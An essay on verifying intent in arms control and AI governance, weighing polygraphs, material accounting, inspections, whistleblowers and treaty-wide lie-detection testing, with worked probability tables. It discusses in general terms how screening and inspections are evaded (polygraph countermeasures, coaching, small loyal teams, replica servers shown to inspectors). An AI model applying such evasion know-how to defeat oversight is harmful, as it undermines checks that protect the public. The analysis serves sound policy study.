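In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so the case never went to trial.

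Ivins's job was to grow anthrax, which gave him a legitimate reason to do much of what the sender would have needed to do. He kept a flask of spores that the FBI considered the source of the attack. Investigators noticed that he had spent many late evenings in the laboratory shortly before the letters went out. He said he went there to get away from problems at home. Investigators could use the laboratory's records to tell when he came and went, but not to check his explanation.

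He also passed a polygraph test in 2002. According to the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), investigators later learned that he had been taking psychiatric medication at the time, and asked two examiners to review his charts. Both saw "classic" signs of countermeasures. The department said he had originally passed because not all examiners in 2002 knew how to recognise such signs.

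Critics of the polygraph saw the second reading of Ivins's charts as an attempt to explain away a failure. It is weaker evidence than a fresh, blind reading would be. If the examiners knew that Ivins had become a suspect, that may have affected what they saw, just as suspicion of Aldrich Ames may have affected the FBI's review of his charts.

It is also not certain that the test failed. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores had come from. The FBI had other evidence against Ivins, but it had also spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom it later cleared and who received a settlement worth about $5.8 million. Ivins may have been guilty and passed the polygraph by skill or luck, or he may have been innocent, in which case the first examiner was right and the two later ones mistook an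 honest man's reactions for countermeasures.

### Who knows what an organisation intends?

Intent is harder to verify in an organisation than in a single scientist, because the people who carry out an organisation's plan may know nothing about it. During the Second World War, thousands of people at Oak Ridge in Tennessee operated machines that enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs. Most did not know what the uranium was for. If they had denied making a bomb, a perfect lie detector would have shown that nearly all of them were telling the truth.

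A government's representatives may not know what it is doing. In April 1961 Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the United Nations, denied that his country had taken part in air raids on Cuba and held up a photograph of a plane that had supposedly belonged to Cuban defectors. The CIA had organised the raids and painted the plane, but Stevenson believed what he was saying because his government had misled him. Anyone who wanted to pass a lie detector test could deliberately do the same, by sending a spokesperson who believes the cover story.

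Testing the leaders instead would help only if their individual opinions revealed what the group would do. Imagine three advisers who have to decide whether their country should build a bomb. Each thinks it should do so only if it faces an attack and a bomb would prevent that attack:

| | Do we face an attack? | Would a bomb prevent it? | Should we build one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | Yes | Yes | Yes |
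| Second adviser | Yes | No | No |
| Third adviser | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose three advisers agree that they should build a bomb only if two reasons for it both hold. One adviser accepts both reasons, and the other two each accept a different one. If they vote directly on whether to build the bomb, they will reject it by two votes to one. If they vote on each reason separately and act on the results, they will build it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. An outsider who could read all three minds perfectly would still need to know how the group makes its decisions to predict what it will do.

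Groups also replace their members. Iran's uranium remained when its supreme leader changed, but any assurance that depended on Ali Khamenei's personal views lost much of its value. Assurances about a laboratory or company can lose value in the same way after an election, a takeover or a resignation.

A signed order, a budget or a delivery schedule may be better evidence of an organisation's intent than any one member's thoughts. But investigators usually have to find such documents, and a careful organisation will limit how many people see them.

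### AI users and developers

AI companies face a version of this problem when someone asks a chatbot a question whose answer has both harmless and dangerous uses. A person who asks how a virus escapes a vaccine may say they are designing a better vaccine, but someone who wants to defeat the vaccine could say the same.

How much the explanation should reassure the company depends, as with a failed polygraph, on how much more often dangerous users give it than honest ones do. If every dangerous user claims to be doing research and 90% of honest ones do, the claim slightly raises the odds that the user is dangerous, multiplying them by about 1.1. It would be reassuring only if dangerous users found it harder to make, but they can type it as easily as anyone else. Proof of a real research job wouldn't be enough either, since Ivins had one.

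Bhatia and Neuman (2026) discuss a related problem in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, which concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as paying a deposit on a flat. A system can check afterwards whether the agent stayed within its budget, but it can't check in the same way whether the agent did what the user wanted, because what the user wanted is in their mind and later feedback depends partly on how things turned out. They therefore want systems to report an estimate of the user's intent and never call it "verified".

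An AI system can misunderstand a user's intent even when the user is honest, and malicious users make the problem worse by trying to mislead it. Courts can still often establish intent beyond reasonable doubt from messages, purchases and preparations. But a chatbot usually has only the conversation, and a user can spread a dangerous project over several accounts so that no single conversation looks alarming.

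Even a sincere promise from a developer is weak evidence of what it will do later, because circumstances change. In 2018 Google said that it would not design AI for weapons. The executives who made that promise may well have been sincere, but the company dropped it in February 2025.

Promises are hardest to keep when breaking them would bring an advantage. Daley observes that a country expecting a lasting lead in AI has little reason to join a scheme that would warn its rivals. A company that expected such a lead would be tempted to reinterpret an earlier commitment to slow down, perhaps while believing it could use the technology more safely than its competitors.

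### How many dangerous people would it take?

These difficulties matter more if one person can do enormous harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines that anybody could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Almost nobody would want to destroy a city, but among billions somebody would, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. He calls the people who would help destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". Punishment won't deter them, and he finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million.

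If a share *p* of people would misuse a technology and *N* people are able to, the chance that at least one of them is willing is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*, assuming that ability and motive are unrelated. The table takes *p* as one in a million. It then adds a lie detector as accurate as the imaginary agency's test at its suspicious threshold, which catches 80% of the dangerous people and wrongly flags 16% of the others:

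| People with the ability | Chance that at least one is willing | Chance after screening | Harmless people flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.2% | 1,600 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 2% | 16,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | 18% | 160,000 |
| 10 million | Over 99.9% | 86% | 1.6 million |

Screening helps most while few people can use a dangerous technology. Bostrom similarly suggests that if only specialists in certain laboratories can use a new biological technology, vetting them more closely could give society a few years to find other protection. Once millions of people can use the technology, even a good test will probably miss someone who intends harm.

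Making people less destructive has the same limitation. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of dangerous people would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. We don't know whether causing a catastrophe with a future technology would take one such person or thousands, and halving their number helps only if the number required falls between the old total and the new one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere across a range of three to six powers of ten, the chance that halving helps is between 5% and 10%.

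Bostrom's general answer is for states to watch people closely enough to stop an attack while it is being prepared, perhaps with cameras and microphones that everyone has to wear. He doesn't claim that a technology dangerous enough to require such surveillance will certainly appear, and he leaves most of the arguments against mass surveillance to others.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković replies that the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to destroy everything, isn't a fixed group. People join it because of what happens to them, and he thinks totalitarian governments and ideologies are an important cause. Reducing their influence would shrink the group, while intrusive surveillance might enlarge it. He also wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance so that governments can avoid the most dangerous ones.

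The warning about surveillance is reasonable, and the table shows that having fewer dangerous people would help a great deal while a technology is still hard to use. But the Ye Wenjie of the title is a scientist in a science-fiction novel who turns against humanity after persecution in China's Cultural Revolution, so her case can't show how common such people are. A better objection to the arithmetic is that ability and motive may be related, since years of laboratory training could deter most people who want to kill at random. That would make *p* smaller among trained scientists than in the general population, but the protection would weaken if AI or other tools made the training unnecessary.

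## What do regulators check instead, and where could lie detection help?

Regulators seldom try to verify intent directly, because the same laboratory or data centre can serve harmless or dangerous purposes. Instead, they count materials, inspect sites, check customers, require records, vet staff, and interview people who might know about a violation. Lie detection could give limited help with these interviews. A test that misses most liars can still expose a secret shared by dozens of people, but it will often miss one that only a few people know.

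### Counting materials

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must keep accounts of their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements. For each facility they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If nothing has gone missing, the balance should be close to zero, whatever the plant's managers intend, but no measurement is exact. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the error in the yearly balance has a standard deviation of 1%, or 80 kilograms. The IAEA assumes that a country could make a bomb from about 8 kilograms. Enough plutonium for ten bombs could therefore disappear and shift the balance by only one standard deviation, which ordinary measurement error often does. Inspectors reduce this problem by balancing the accounts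 more often and by using cameras and seals, but they still can't account for material in a secret plant.

Accounting works even less well for germs, because a thief can take a drop from a vial and grow more. In 2009 the Army laboratory at Fort Detrick, where Bruce Ivins had worked on anthrax, suspended most of its research to check its stocks. It found more than 9,000 vials that were not listed in its database.

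AI chips are easier to count, since they have serial numbers and don't multiply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests tracking random samples of chips from factory to destruction. This would show where the chips are, but not what people use them for.

### Inspections, customers and records

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member country demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. The inspected country can still cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter. Inspectors may find a banned chemical, but not one removed before they arrived. No country has yet demanded such an inspection (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*), so nobody knows how well one would work.

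Someone may also stage what the inspectors see. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, an American server manufacturer, with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the men had allegedly already shipped the real servers, so they showed inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether the equipment runs, and compare the people they meet with a list of names they received in advance.

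Sellers have to make their own checks. Under US export rules, a company that notices a "red flag" must look into it before selling, and can't protect itself by avoiding the information. One official example of a red flag is a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers. The check can expose a mismatch between a customer and a purchase, but not a front company with a believable business. Comparing a customer's stated purpose with its line of business is unobtrusive but not very effective, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Manufacturers are also generally not responsible for what happens after a reseller sells their chips, unless they knew about it.

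Records can help investigators reconstruct what happened. American laboratories that hold the most tightly regulated pathogens must log who enters the storage areas and when. Such a log can show that a scientist worked late, as in the Ivins case, but not why. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose similar controls in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* for data that could help an AI system design dangerous viruses. Approved users would analyse the most sensitive data inside a secure computer system instead of downloading it, and the system would record what they did. For less sensitive data, software could flag somebody who downloads an unusual amount in the week before leaving a job, but that person may be stealing the data or may just want to finish a paper at a new university.

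### Vetting people who handle pathogens

A staff reliability programme checks whether people are fit to work with something dangerous, both before and after they start. The US military has run one for nuclear weapons since the 1960s. Commanders review medical and personnel records, and colleagues have to report worrying changes such as heavy drinking. In the 1970s and 1980s the military removed a few per cent of the staff each year, often for drug or alcohol abuse. The programme clearly finds people who shouldn't be near a nuclear weapon, but it can't show how many of them would ever have misused one.

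After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress required everyone with access to listed dangerous pathogens and toxins to pass an FBI background check. The FBI looks for disqualifying facts, including serious criminal convictions, illegal drug use and past commitment to a psychiatric hospital. The check covers a person's documented past, and Ivins kept his access for years under these rules.

After the FBI named Ivins as the sender in 2008, some officials wanted all such laboratories to have a reliability programme like the military's. Their case grew stronger in 2011, when a panel made up largely of psychiatrists reviewed his medical records and concluded that his long history of mental illness would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the Army had known about it.

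Many scientists opposed a national programme. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against one because the evidence that it would stop an insider was too limited to justify the burden on research. A National Research Council committee that reported the same year also put more weight on a workplace culture in which people raise concerns about their colleagues.

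The main difficulty is that a warning sign looks much clearer once investigators have identified a culprit. Imagine that 10,000 people have access to dangerous pathogens and one of them would misuse that access. If that person has a serious psychiatric history, and so do 5% of the others, a rule against such histories will exclude the dangerous person and about 500 harmless people. The rule may also discourage scientists from getting treatment, which could make laboratories less safe.

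As a compromise, the government issued rules in 2012 that require laboratories working with the most dangerous agents, such as anthrax and Ebola, to assess people's suitability before giving them access and to keep assessing them afterwards. Laboratories must also give staff a way to report their own problems or a colleague's. Each laboratory designs its own assessment, so a careless laboratory may miss much of what a conscientious one would notice.

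### Interviews and whistleblowers

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview a facility's staff with representatives of the host government present. Inspectors can check the staff's answers against one another and against the records. But staff who want to reveal something know the government is listening, and those who have never heard of a secret project can honestly deny it exists.

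Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, United Nations inspectors had the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private. Many scientists insisted on a government witness or a tape recorder. This looked suspicious, yet Iraq no longer had the weapons the inspectors were looking for. The scientists may have wanted to be able to prove to a brutal government that they had revealed no secrets.

A whistleblower decides to reveal a violation, whereas someone in an interview may reveal one by accident. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects in major cases. According to Scher, it has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for people who expose secret AI projects, and asylum for them and their families. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*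 (2025), a draft treaty that Scher uses as a starting point, warns that governments may see such payments as bribing their citizens to defect.

Whistleblowers can reveal what no inspector would find, but nobody can count on one coming forward. Biopreparat, which ran much of the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed tens of thousands of people, yet it had existed for about 15 years when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. Informants can also lie. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used his story to help justify the invasion of Iraq.

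### Two views of lie detection in AI agreements

RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) proposed supplementing physical inspections under a disarmament agreement by searching for violations "in people, not in places." The search would have focused on people at various levels who knew about a violation.

The idea is attractive for AI because some of the most important research leaves little physical evidence. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but testing a new idea may take very few. According to an analysis Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight advanced chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

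Scher's paper lists 28 mechanisms that governments could use to verify a ban on certain kinds of AI research. One is to use polygraphs and other lie detectors when interviewing researchers who have the relevant skills and officials who would probably know about a secret project. Scher accepts that scientists have not shown the polygraph to be a reliable screening tool, but argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. The paper also proposes funding research into better lie detection, which would make interviews and public statements more credible. Of the eight mechanisms for finding secret projects, it ranks lie detection seventh in priority and whistleblowers first.

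Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. Three involve monitoring chips, and the other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. The researchers favour interviews and whistleblowers partly because governments could start using them quickly, without inventing new hardware. Inspectors would meet staff regularly and in person, which would make it harder for an employer or government to silence a whistleblower. To protect trade secrets, inspectors would keep their questions within a narrow scope agreed by both sides.

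They acknowledge that better lie detection could make such interviews more reliable, but decline to recommend developing it "due to its potential for abuse". They leave it off their list of research priorities for the same reason.

These positions differ mainly over whether anyone should build a better polygraph, and less over today's. Scher also worries that governments could use verification for political repression. But Scher lists options for further study, some of which may prove undesirable, whereas Baker and colleagues have already decided that this technology is too dangerous to promote.

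Other researchers are more confident that governments can manage without lie detection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider whistleblowers and interviews likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how loyal the conspirators are and how well they lie. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, find that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. But their most promising example concerns data centres, which are much easier to find than a few researchers with eight chips.

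Scher's point about weak signals is sound if investigators have a good way to follow them up. At its friendly threshold, the imaginary agency's test flags 20% of deceivers and 0.4% of truthful people. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance leading AI systems, and guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into such research to 1–10% of its earlier level. Suppose 200 of 20,000 people with these skills (1%) break the rules. The test would flag about 40 violators and 79 innocent people. About a third of those flagged would be violators, a far higher share than in a search for spies, because violators would be more common. But the other 160 violators would pass, so passing would be very weak evidence of innocence.

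### Questioning a whole laboratory

Inspectors who want to know whether a laboratory is hiding a project don't need to catch everyone involved, because one person may be enough to start an investigation. Suppose they question all 50 members of staff with the same test. If everybody is hiding the project, the chance that the test flags at least one person is

1 − 0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 99.999%

If there is no project, each person still has a 0.4% chance of failing, and the chance of at least one false alarm is

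1 − 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 18%

These calculations assume that each result is independent of the others. The result depends heavily on how many people know:

| Staff who know about the project | Chance of flagging at least one of them | Chance of flagging anyone at all |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 89% | 91% |
| 5 | 67% | 73% |
| 2 | 36% | 47% |
| 1 | 20% | 34% |
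| 0 | No one to catch | 18% |

The right-hand column shows what inspectors would see, since they don't know in advance who is guilty. A laboratory where five people are hiding a project is about four times as likely to produce a flag as an honest one. If 1 in 20 laboratories hides a project of this size, a flag raises the chance that a laboratory is guilty from 5% to about 17%. If everyone there passes, the chance falls to just under 2%.

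Inspectors could reduce false alarms by investigating only when at least two people fail. An honest laboratory would then have a 1.7% chance of an investigation instead of 18%. If all 50 people were hiding something, the inspectors would still almost certainly find out. But their chance of investigating a five-person project would fall from 73% to 33%. If a treaty covered 100 honest laboratories, each round of tests would lead to about 18 needless investigations if inspectors acted on a single failure, and about two if they required at least two.

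In practice the results would not be independent. If the question is whether anyone has done "prohibited research", and the whole laboratory worries that one of its experiments might count, many honest people could fail for the same reason. Inspectors could then mistake several failures for strong evidence of a violation. They could reduce this risk by agreeing on precise definitions with the laboratory beforehand.

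### Coaching, small teams and automated research

The people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to prepare for the test. If coaching cut the chance of flagging a liar from 20% to 5%, the test would still have a 92% chance of catching at least one of 50 conspirators, but only a 23% chance if there were five. If a government found a coaching method that made liars look exactly like truthful people, it could teach the method to everyone on the project, and the test would be worthless however many people took it.

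A government can also keep the team small. Baker and colleagues counted 287 publicly credited contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many other people who might notice a violation, such as data centre staff. A project of that size would be hard to hide from a group test. But a violator could choose a few loyal people, watch them closely and give everyone else a believable cover story. The rest of the staff could then answer honestly, as at Oak Ridge.

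Scher expects AI systems to do much or even all of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need computing power but very few human experts. If a project that once needed 50 people needs only two, the test has a 36% chance of flagging at least one of them.

Some people would probably still know about violations, because humans may still lead organisations, build data centres and oversee AI systems, as Baker and colleagues point out. They also suggest requiring developers to train AI research systems to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. Somebody could remove that training, but that person might then reveal the violation. Scher adds that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, although AI systems are easier to copy and harder to find.

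### What would a far more accurate detector change?

An essay published by Edge predicts that reliable lie detection will arrive long before full mind reading and will change almost everything. Suppose scientists built a detector that catches 99% of liars and wrongly flags only 1 truthful person in 10,000. Inspectors who questioned the same 50 people would have a 99% chance of catching the only one who knew about a secret project. If the laboratory were honest, questioning all 50 would have a 0.5% chance of raising a false alarm.

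Such a detector could make some treaties possible by letting honest governments prove their honesty, which they often cannot do today. A general who truthfully answers one agreed question, such as "Do you know of any undeclared weapons?", gives away far fewer military secrets than one who opens a base to inspectors. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) lists reliable lie detection among the technologies that could help a single authority take charge of the world. Bostrom thinks such an authority could prevent dangerous arms races.

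The detector could also help check informants' claims. Inspectors could have asked Curveball whether he had seen the mobile laboratories. A genuine whistleblower would have good reason to volunteer for the test, since passing it would make a frightening and perhaps incredible story easier to believe. This may be the least troubling use of the technology, provided whistleblowers can refuse the test without losing protection.

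For a treaty, though, both sides would have to trust the machine. Each might suspect the other of tampering with it or secretly learning to beat it, so they would probably have to build and test it together. They would also have to get the right people to take the test. Nevill's *Lies, damned lies, and polygraphs* recounts that President Ronald Reagan authorised random polygraph tests for senior US officials in 1985, but backed down after Secretary of State George Shultz said that if asked, he would take one test and then resign. If a government couldn't persuade its own foreign minister to accept testing, a rival government would probably find it even harder. A refusal would also prove little, because ministers have many legitimate secrets to protect.

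The detector also would not show whether an honest belief was true or would last. The economist David Friedman notes that a machine that detects only what people believe would give an advantage to those who are good at believing what they want to believe. For example, a minister could sincerely think of a weapons project as defensive research. Governments would also have to repeat the tests in case plans changed.

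Lie detection would be much easier to use for coercion than for cooperation, because a government doesn't need a rival's consent to test its own citizens. An early version of *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that better lie detection could build trust between groups, but could also help a regime hire only "true believers" and remove anyone who isn't one. A later version lists lie detection among the technologies that could help a dictator find dissidents and conspirators.

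Today's inaccurate methods put some limit on such a purge. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that any system for predicting threats forces a ruler to choose between missing real opponents and angering loyal people with false accusations. Imagine a regime with a million officials, 10,000 of whom secretly oppose it:

| | Test with the friendly threshold | Far more accurate detector |
|---|---:|---:|
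| Opponents found | 2,000 | 9,900 |
| Opponents missed | 8,000 | 100 |
| Loyal officials wrongly flagged | 3,960 | 99 |

With the accurate detector, the regime could remove almost all of its opponents while accusing very few of its supporters. It could also ask each official about their friends, so every test would put others at risk.

An accurate lie detector could make torture more effective too. Victims of torture may say anything to make it stop, which is one reason their answers are unreliable. Friedman argues that with an accurate detector, interrogators could continue until it showed that the victim was telling the truth. The public might also object less, since the authorities could claim that an innocent prisoner could end the torture just by saying he was innocent.

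A democratic country could limit these dangers by protecting the right to refuse a test and restricting the questions, but those laws would not bind a dictatorship that bought or copied the machine. A repressive government could start using the detector as soon as it had one, while the treaty benefits depend on rival governments agreeing to the tests, building a machine they both trust and letting the right people answer. This asymmetry is a good reason for Baker and colleagues' caution. Still, declining to fund the research might not prevent the invention, since governments that want such a machine for repression can pay for it themselves.
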